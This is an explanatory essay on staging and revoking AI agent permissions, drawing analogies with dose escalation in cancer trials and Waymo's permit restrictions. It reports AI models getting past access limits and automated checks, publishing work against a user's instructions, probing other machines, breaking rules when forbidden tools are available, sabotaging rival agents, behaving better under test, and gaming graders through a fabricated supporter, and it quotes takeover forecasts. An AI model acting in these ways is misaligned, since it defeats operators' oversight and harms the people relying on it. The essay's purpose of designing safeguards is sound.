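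Without the second near miss, the agent's permissions could have risen to a level where the worst possible loss was $1,600 after 119 clean decisions, or about six days. Now it needs 249 clean decisions before its daily cap rises to $560 and another 348 before the cap rises to $784, a total of 597 decisions over about 30 days. If a problem goes unnoticed for two days, the worst possible loss at the $784 cap would be $1,568.

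Allowing only one restart in the fast phase also limits the agent's chances to pass by luck. An agent exactly at the tolerable failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a level in one attempt and about a 10% chance in two. With unlimited restarts, it would be certain to pass eventually.

These numbers hold only if the shop notices every failure. If it noticed only 13.6%, the full climb would take about 3,300 apparently clean decisions, or more than five months. The shop can estimate its own detection rate by slipping ten wrong refunds into the list a clerk reviews. If she finds six, the number of decisions needed for level 4 rises from 59 to 99. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, but it is better than assuming she finds everything.

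The owner should make the final decision, because the count can't show whether the coming month will resemble the last. But a person's approval is a weak safeguard if the agent argues for its own promotion. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favor, and the analysts accepted that option 86% of the time. The owner should therefore decide from the payment company's records before reading anything the agent has written about its performance.

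## Stepping down, pausing and restoring permissions

The lamp shop's promotion rule covers when the refund agent moves up or stays where it is. The shop also needs to decide how far to lower the agent's permissions after real harm, who may lower them and what would justify raising them again.

### How trials lower a dose

A cancer trial has separate rules for lowering the doses of current and new patients. A patient who has a dose-limiting toxicity drops one level for her next course, although Dancey and colleagues note that such patients generally leave the study instead. New patients start one level lower only after a second dose-limiting toxicity at the same level.

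In the 26-patient simulation by Simon and colleagues, three patients had a serious reaction at level 15 early enough to have another course, and each stepped down to level 14 for it. None had a second serious reaction. But patient 19 did so well at level 14 that the rule returned her to level 15, where she had moderate toxicity. One good course was enough to restore the dose that had harmed her, even though the same patient's reactions varied widely from one course to the next in this simulated trial.

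An operator can lower an agent's permissions sooner than a trial would lower a patient's dose, and can wait longer before restoring them. A patient on a lower dose may lose her chance of benefit, whereas an agent with fewer permissions only takes up more of the shop clerks' time. Copies of an agent also share a model, so a serious failure in one copy is evidence about the rest. If a copy fails seriously at one branch of a chain of lamp shops, the chain should check the copies at its other branches without waiting for a second failure.

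Three cases from 2026 differ widely in what triggered the reduction and how much it covered.

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Scope | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | Immediate | One session | New sessions start in auto mode by default |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Several incidents during internal use | Not published | All internal use of the model | New tests, retraining and monitoring |
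| Waymo's driverless cars | Repeated incidents on freeways | Six days after the main incident | Driverless freeway driving in California | Proof that the company has fixed the problem |

### An automatic fallback

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is the fastest of the three reductions because nobody has to notice a problem first.

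Neither limit is easy to reach by accident. The check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's March test. If such errors were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, and it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to accumulate 20. When an agent reaches either limit, probably either it has kept attempting something the check blocks or the check is wrongly blocking actions the job requires. Single blocks are much more common. Anthropic reports at least one in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, and a limit of one block would interrupt all of those sessions.

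However, the count doesn't reflect severity. An attempt to shut down training jobs running on hundreds of chips counts as one block, the same as an attempt to delete a single file. The lamp shop could count minor blocks this way but step down immediately after any attempt that would have scored 7 or more on its harm scale.

Manual approval can also be the less cautious setting. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did, although a user who has just seen three blocks may pay closer attention. Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who turns auto mode off to be safer could therefore let the agent run any Python program without asking. An operator should check what an older setting allows before relying on it as a fallback.

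### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and it gave staff limited, monitored access. In July, OpenAI described behavior that its existing tests had not revealed.

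Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one exercise it spent an hour finding a way past the limits on its outside access, then published a result that its user had asked it to share only within the company. The exercise's public instructions called for publication, but the user's instructions took priority. In another case it worked around an automated check that had blocked it, and openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable to a system that reviewed actions one at a time.

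OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, the kind of failure Summer Yue suspected in her inbox. It trained the model to retain them better. A new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

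To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every miss minor. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

The misses deserve a closer look:

- The model started a second agent with its approval prompts switched off, which the job didn't require.
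- It explored other machines that its user controlled, and tried without success to enter some that belonged to colleagues, for no good reason.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every program it had the power to stop on one machine, but the command timed out.

Little or no damage seems to have followed. But the command timed out by luck, not because anyone had built a safeguard, so under the lamp shop's approach to near misses, the third case would count as though the command had worked. The second case resembles the behavior that led to the pause, since the model was again testing the limits of its access.

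The evidence for restoring access is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI does not report the number of sessions. If there had been 300 independent sessions without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still have been 1%. The replayed situations also came from known incidents, so they are a weak test of how the model behaves in new situations. OpenAI adds that a replay may not provoke the same behavior, partly because of randomness and partly because it could not perfectly reconstruct the original conditions.

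Restoring only limited access, under monitoring, was a sensible response to this uncertainty because the retrained model, like a new patient in a trial, had only a short record. The company paused again in September after a research model gained internet access that nobody had granted it, so the July repairs had not solved the wider problem of containing such models.

### Waymo's freeways

California licenses driverless cars in stages. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Under the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026), each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary-sized vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its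 hardware, software and operations are safe.

Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. Even after 50,000 miles without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, assuming failures are independent. Much therefore depends on the safety case and on what regulators can do after they grant a permit.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, received California's permit to test with a safety driver in 2014 and its permit to test without one in 2018. California DMV (2021) announced Waymo's deployment permit, which allowed the company to charge for its service. Few companies have progressed this far. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six that have received permits to test without one.

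Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. It brought the rides back gradually, starting in Phoenix on July 29, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On November 11, the department barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). The service on city streets continued.

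The order reduced one permission, roughly the equivalent of an agent's network reach. The April rules allow targeted limits like this on location, speed, weather or fleet size, and they also allow California to suspend a permit. The state has used full withdrawal too, taking away both the deployment permit and the permit to test without a driver from Cruise, another robotaxi company.

A narrow restriction made sense because the failures came from a particular situation, freeway closures. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. A good average across all roads can hide a fault that appears only at freeway closures, but such a fault is little reason to take the cars off city streets. The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the department acted on near misses instead of waiting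 for a construction worker to get hurt.

Waymo then went further than the order and paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's authority covers only that state, but a fault in shared software can affect cars elsewhere. The company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which let it gather evidence at a lower level of autonomy.

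The first restoration had failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a department statement that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo now has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is a better test than a period without incidents, because a car can drive many freeway miles without meeting a closure.

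Six days passed between the Burlingame incident and the order. California has a much faster procedure for emergencies, in which local officials can declare an area closed and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The lamp shop could similarly let any clerk stop the agent at once, while the owner would decide later whether a lasting reduction in its permissions is needed and when to lift it.

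### What a step down cannot undo

Lowering a dose helps most when the drug leaves the body and the damaged tissue recovers, as patients' bone marrow did after treatment with pyrazine diazohydroxide. Neither a lower dose nor a longer wait repairs permanent damage.

Some harm appears only after the dose has been lowered. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites pooled results from 576 melanoma patients who took nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Among patients who developed a given side effect, the median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems. A doctor who lowers the dose because of a rash may therefore still see other side effects two months later.

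Information is harder to remove than a drug. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result its model had published, a faster method for training a small language model, but other people had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries in the same public contest cited the withdrawn work. One came from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had found the result and built on it while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the contest.

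This leak probably helped the other contestants more than it hurt anyone. But a list of the lamp shop's customers could spread the same way, and lowering the refund agent's permissions afterwards would not undo the leak. To prevent that kind of harm, the operator has to rely on limits set beforehand.

### What to revoke, and who can do it

Switching off an agent doesn't necessarily stop its work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how helper agents can keep running, unseen, after an operator terminates the agent that started them. A stop order should therefore pass down to every helper. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how agents should share work, would make this easier by giving each helper only the access its own task requires. It also calls for automated revocation.

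*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancelling a password or access key can block future reading but cannot recall information that someone has already received. It also does not cancel a request that the agent has already submitted, which only the service handling the request may be able to stop. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that withdrawing permission should halt pending automated work and, where the rules require it, trigger the deletion of data.

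The lamp shop could prepare a list like this one in advance. Some entries apply only if the shop has given the agent the relevant access.

| What to revoke | Example | Who can do it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent's key to the payment system | The owner or the payment company | Refunds already paid |
| Scheduled jobs | A batch of refunds due at midnight | Whoever runs the shop's computers | Jobs that have already started |
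| Delegated agents | An e-mail agent acting on the refund agent's notes | That agent's operator | Messages already sent |
| Submitted requests | A refund awaiting confirmation | The payment company | Anything it has already processed |
| Stored information | Saved letters and addresses | The owner, for the shop's own copies | Copies held elsewhere |

The person who notices trouble may not be able to do any of this. Yue could see what was happening to her inbox but had to run to another computer to stop it. If the refund agent sends a $40 refund every two minutes and a clerk needs 20 minutes to reach the owner, the agent can spend its $400 daily allowance in that time. The clerk therefore needs a way to suspend the payment key herself.

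The shop should also measure how long a stop takes. One of the tests in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) withdraws permission while a message is on its way, and a system passes only if nothing takes effect after the withdrawal. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording the delay, the actions completed before the stop and any remaining exposure, and calling in people if the stop takes longer than a preset limit. The shop could rehearse a stop with a test account every few months.

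*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several reasons other than misconduct to revoke access, including the end of a task, a leaked credential and a change of model or prompt. An agent that has finished its task no longer needs access, even if its record is perfect.

Stopping an agent halfway through a job can cause new mistakes. The agent may have sent a refund without marking the complaint as resolved, and a clerk who sees the open complaint could pay the customer again. Before taking over, the clerk should check with the payment company which refunds went through.

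### Lowering one dial for the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent is at level 4 when the payment company's confirmations start arriving late. The agent treats the unconfirmed refunds as failed and sends them again. Six customers each receive $40 twice, and the shop loses $240 before a clerk finds the duplicates in the daily check.

The clerk suspends the payment key, and the owner looks for the cause. All six mistakes are duplicate refunds, so the owner restores the key with one restriction.

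| Dial | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Sends refunds, and can resend them if no confirmation arrives | Sends each refund once; a clerk handles missing confirmations |
| Spending authority | $40 per refund, $400 in any 24 hours | Unchanged |
| Unsupervised horizon | 20 refunds or four hours | Unchanged |
| Network reach | The order system and the payment company | Unchanged |

Cutting the cap to $20 per refund would have made each duplicate smaller, but it would have left the fault in place and stopped the agent from paying fair claims above $20. A long pause would have sent every complaint back to the clerks. The narrower restriction has to hold even if the agent stops following its instructions, so the shop's payment software, rather than the prompt, should block a second attempt at the same refund.

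The shop can then repair the fault by attaching a unique reference to each refund, which lets the payment company recognize a repeat and pay only once. Before the shop restores the agent's ability to resend, it should test the agent with late confirmations. If one refund in 50 has a late confirmation and the agent sends 20 refunds a day, ordinary work would take almost five months to produce the 59 clean cases that the shop requires for level 4. In a copy of the system, the shop can delay the confirmations on purpose and run 59 varied cases in an afternoon.

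Even then, a clerk should approve the first live resends, because the copy may not behave exactly like the real payment system. If the owner had found no common cause for the six duplicates, she would have had no basis for choosing a dial, and the payment key should have stayed suspended.

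## Whether safe behaviour at one level predicts the next

When the lamp shop raises the refund agent's cap or lets it resend payments again, it assumes that an agent that behaved well at one permission level will probably behave well at the next. Every promotion rule depends on this assumption, but a clean record can't establish it, because the 3/*n* calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate only at the level where the shop collected the record.

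Cancer investigators fill this gap by also assuming that toxicity rises smoothly with the dose. In Simon and colleagues' model, with the values from their chloroquinoxaline trial, if a dose causes dose-limiting toxicity in 10% of patients, raising it by 40% would cause it in about 17%, and raising it by another 40% would cause it in about 25%. Investigators can plan for increases of this size, but operators have no comparable curve for an AI agent's permissions.

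### The case for moving up in steps

An increase in permissions can be so small that the agent's job barely changes. An agent allowed to refund up to $56 instead of $40 still reads complaints from the same customers, with the same tools and instructions. If it handled those complaints well under the old limit, the extra $16 is unlikely to change that.

The prediction also doesn't have to be right every time. When the refund agent paid six customers twice, the shop lost $240 and found a fault it could fix for every higher level. An operator who grants broad permissions on the first day would lose much more money before finding the same fault.

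Staged permissions also test the agent in real work, where results can be very different from those in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

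Finally, a steady trend across levels is evidence about the next one. If 2.1%, 1.9% and 2.0% of refunds are mistaken at three successive caps, the size of the cap seems to have little effect on the error rate, and the shop can reasonably expect about 2% at the fourth.

How much a trend proves depends on the number of steps, though, not the number of refunds. Suppose the agent has moved up four times without a sudden rise in mistakes. If we treated every probability of a sudden rise at each step as equally likely before the first one, the chance that the fifth step brings one is 1 in 6, whether the shop checked 50 decisions at each level or 50,000. A company that runs agents for thousands of shops could learn more by pooling results from steps of the same kind, although copies of one model would add less evidence than the same number of independent agents.

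### Actions that were impossible before

A higher level may also let the agent do something it could not do before, in which case its earlier behaviour provides no trend to extrapolate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that the space of possible failures grows exponentially as operators grant more autonomy. Counting combinations of tools gives some support for this. Ten tools have 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the number. Most are harmless, but an operator has to find the ones that aren't. In an example from the same paper, The AI Scientist, an agent built to do research by itself, wrote code that kept relaunching it until a person stepped in.

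Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent ran the best experiment on added actions. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), they gave five models ordinary jobs in a simulated workplace, such as tidying a mailbox or moving a dataset. They independently varied how urgent the job was, whether the agent could still see the rules that limited it, and whether the software offered an action that broke those rules. In the mailbox job, for example, the forbidden action was deleting messages. The agent could always finish the job without it.

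The table combines urgent and ordinary jobs, with 300 runs in each cell.

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the rules | 0% of runs broke them | 9.3% |
| Rules have dropped out of the agent's working text | 0% | 55% |

Each row shows what happens when an operator adds one action. After 300 clean runs in the left-hand column, the 3/*n* calculation would correctly put the failure rate at that level below 1%, but the rate at the next level was 9.3% or 55%. Results at the lower level also didn't indicate which rate to expect, because the agents without rules looked as safe as the others until they could do something the rules prohibited.

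The rise was sudden, but the experiment can't show how violations change as access increases gradually, because the action was either available or not. The effects of the two changes also can't simply be added. Making the action available raised violations by 9 percentage points when the rules were visible, and hiding the rules had no effect when the action was unavailable, but making both changes raised violations by 55 points. Urgency had a much smaller effect, raising the rate in the worst condition from 49% to 61%.

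Ying and colleagues then tried ten more jobs under the worst condition, and agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs. In one job, which closely resembles the lamp shop's, the agent was supposed to let someone else pay the refund, but it sent the money itself in 12 of 25 runs. When the researchers repeated all ten jobs with the rules visible, agents broke no rules in 250 runs, although the forbidden actions were still available.

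The 55% and 62% figures partly reflect the agents' not knowing the rules, since a new clerk who hadn't been told to wait for approval might also send the money. The researchers also removed the rules deliberately, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. But Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent seems to have lost an instruction in this way. In a further test, Ying and colleagues condensed the agent's history but kept the rules, and the agent broke them in none of 100 runs. When the condensed version left the rules out, it broke them in 87% of runs. Before permitting a new action, an operator should check that the agent still has the rules after a long session.

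### From proposing to acting

Moving the refund agent from level 2, where it recommends refunds, to level 4, where it sends them, also adds a new kind of action. Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested a similar change in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They asked two models to transfer money, under rules that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Each model received the same requests and rules with and without a tool for making transfers.

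Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral 7B did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request. With the tool, both models often made or attempted forbidden transfers.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, with the tool | Mistral 7B, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
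| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000 because of the limit. With the tool, it sent two transfers of $1,000.

Part of the increase was inevitable, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. Both models are also old and much weaker than today's agents, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would behave. The experiment still gives the lamp shop a reason not to treat sound recommendations at level 2 as evidence that the agent will make sound payments at level 4.

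One response is to split the step into smaller ones. The shop, for example, could stop requiring the clerk's approval for one refund in ten. This doesn't work for every action, because some permissions, such as access to the backups, can't be divided this way.

The other reply is to simulate the action first. Yu and colleagues also ran their requests with a transfer tool that blocked forbidden payments and recorded each attempt. With requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs. When the tool let such transfers through, only 41% of runs ended in a completed violation. An operator can therefore connect a new tool, block its effects and count the forbidden actions the agent attempts. *PropensityBench* similarly tests what a model would do if it had dangerous capabilities.

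A simulation should include the agent's old work as well as the new action. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites tests in which agents used no more authority than they needed in fewer than 15% of requests. Broad tools were often easier to use, because a narrow tool might require the agent to name a folder or an account. If the lamp shop added a tool that could edit any order, the agent might start using it for jobs it had done safely with a narrower one. Its record on those jobs would then no longer apply.

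### The same permissions, presented differently

An agent's behavior can change sharply even when its permissions stay the same. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had pairs of agents prepare separate software releases on shared machines. Each agent was responsible only for its own release, but nothing stopped it from cancelling the other's work. The experiment varied three things:

- whether the agent's reward depended on its own result or on beating the other agent;
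- whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent;
- whether the agent received a statement of what the interference would achieve.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Reward and presentation | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either reward; interference not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result; listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
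| Own result; listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent; listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent; listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The results with the competitive reward allow a rough test of whether harm rises smoothly. DeepSeek's count rose from 0 to 3 when the action appeared in the list. Extending that trend would have predicted about 6 after the next change, but the actual count was 48. For GLM-5, the same method would have predicted 12, which is much closer to the actual count of 18. The same small changes therefore produced a fairly gradual rise in GLM-5 and a jump in DeepSeek.

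Both changes altered the presentation and left the agent's permissions as they were. The second probably had a larger effect because it gave the agent a reason to interfere. An operator might make either change without thinking of it as a promotion. For example, if a chain of lamp shops started ranking its refund agents against each other, its permission record would not change.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs across several conditions. Each model had only ten runs in the harshest condition, so its failure rate there could still be as high as 26%.

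When the newer models declined to interfere, they cited harm or unfairness to the other agent about 88% of the time, and the fact that the work wasn't theirs about 28% of the time. A model that reasons this way may behave well as long as it can see that someone would be harmed. If the refund agent pays for an undamaged lamp, the customer benefits and no one is obviously harmed, so a concern for fairness might not stop it.

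Predicting an agent's behaviour is less important when software blocks forbidden actions. In a second simulated workplace, Kanchi tested software that refused any action on the other agent's work. Without the software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. Both figures fell to zero when the software was used. But some agents still exaggerated the urgency of their own work to jump the queue, which the software couldn't detect because they were changing only their own records. Similarly, a payment company can limit the refund agent to $40 but can't tell whether the agent has described an undamaged lamp as broken.

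### An agent that knows it is on trial

A patient's liver breaks down a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model may be able to tell from the text it reads that it is being tested, and may behave better then than it would elsewhere. Safety researchers now treat this as a practical problem because it could make any record of safe behaviour misleading.

Kanchi's results show how hard it is to measure the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered, but it may have held back because it recognized the experiment as a test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also never interfered, and its results didn't raise the same concern, so a model can avoid interfering without recognizing a test. That doesn't show what Opus 5.5 would have done if it had believed the situation was real.

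Staged permissions can create this problem even if the agent never suspects a test. At level 3, the refund agent's instructions probably mention that a clerk approves each refund, and at level 4 they no longer do. An agent that is careful only when someone is checking would have a perfect record at level 3, and promotion to level 4 would remove its reason to be careful.

Testing agents during real work helps because the test then differs less from the job. *AutoHoney* places realistic opportunities for misconduct in codebases that people actually use.

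The lamp shop could run a simple version of its own. It could tell the agent that nobody will check a random half of its refunds, but have the clerk keep checking them all. After 30 days at 20 refunds a day, each half would contain 300 refunds. If the clerk found six mistakes in the half the agent thought she was checking and 18 in the other, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The shop would lose no money to wrong payments, but it would have to mislead its agent. A capable agent might doubt what it was told, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

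### Rare disasters

Small samples seldom contain rare disasters, and a higher level usually makes each one more damaging. But some failures are rare only because the conditions that cause them are rare. Suppose the refund agent's rules drop out of its working text once in every 200 decisions, and it then breaks them 55% of the time, as in the Tencent experiment. It would fail about once in 364 decisions and have an 85% chance of making the 59 clean decisions the shop requires for level 4.

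If the shop removed the rules in a copy of the system, it would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one violation in five runs. Deliberately creating rare conditions can therefore replace much of the waiting, as it did with the late payment confirmations.

This works only for conditions somebody has thought of. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that agents meet situations their designers didn't anticipate. They also describe goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in use. The refund agent might have learned to close complaints quickly instead of fairly. At level 3, a clerk who rejects unfair refunds would hide the difference, but at level 4 the quickest way to close a complaint might be to pay the refund.

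For failures that nobody has foreseen, the only protection is to limit the damage beforehand, as the shop's $4,000 total does for refunds.

### Stronger models

Replacing an agent's model while keeping its permissions is like giving a new drug at the old drug's dose. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that a stronger model will be no less safe than the one it replaces. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often an agent completed its task and how often it exceeded its authority. In the Tencent experiment's ten additional jobs, the five models broke the rules in 30% to 92% of runs. Claude Sonnet improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 5.5 in Kanchi's test, but nobody could have inferred that from the older model's record.

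The reply is that a new record takes little time to build, because the shop can move a new model quickly through the low levels, as it would a retrained one. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. By the same reasoning, such a certificate should lapse when the model changes.

A new record is useful only if someone can recognize the new model's mistakes. As a model becomes better than the people checking it, they may notice a smaller share of its failures on the hardest decisions. The record would then be weaker evidence of safety, even though it showed no more failures than before. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

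Refunds would stay checkable for a long time because the payment company records where the money went, but open-ended work is harder to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. Operators can most easily collect long records on checkable tasks, so a superhuman system may have its longest record on the tasks that are least informative about how it would do the work people want to give it.

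### Whether to climb at all

Some researchers would remove the top of the ladder altogether. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They rank systems by how much the model decides:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that people have written.
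3. The model chooses which tool to use and how.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. The model writes and runs new code.

They prefer systems that keep some human control. They think the highest level is dangerous because an agent free to write and run any code could override the people in charge, so safe behaviour at lower levels would not justify allowing it.

Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on research, product descriptions, case studies and news reports, not on measurements of harm at each level. They acknowledge that more autonomy makes agents more helpful. Their top level, at which agents write and run new code, is hard to apply today because coding agents do this all the time. But in the text they define a fully autonomous agent as one that does so "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent in a sealed environment isn't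 fully autonomous, and their argument supports always keeping the environment sealed. That rule is more practical and resembles Taneja and Weber's list of actions that always require approval.

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the technology itself. In one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think the useful question is then how to make trials faster. In the lamp shop, the slow part is the clerk's checking, and better tests could shorten it without lowering the standard.

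Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. California's order against Waymo, which barred its driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets, seems closer to the institutional flexibility they want.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI models on human ratings, is much more pessimistic. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted at length in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them.

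One of his reasons applies directly to rules for promoting agents. Field reports that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In one safety evaluation, a Claude agent posted malicious code and then invented a supporter to persuade the person who had to accept the code.

A promotion rule is also a form of grading. If a trustworthy agent and an agent that has learned to satisfy graders would both make 59 clean decisions, those decisions can't distinguish between them, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't help. The shop would need checks whose results the second agent couldn't anticipate, such as calls to customers it had refused. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better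 than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

His forecast is one expert's judgment, and the lamp shop doesn't have to know whether it is right. The shop's strongest reason for moving in steps is that a bad prediction at level 4 costs a few hundred dollars. A laboratory whose model could do irreversible damage at its lowest useful permission level doesn't have that protection, so it would have to know before the first step how the model would behave.
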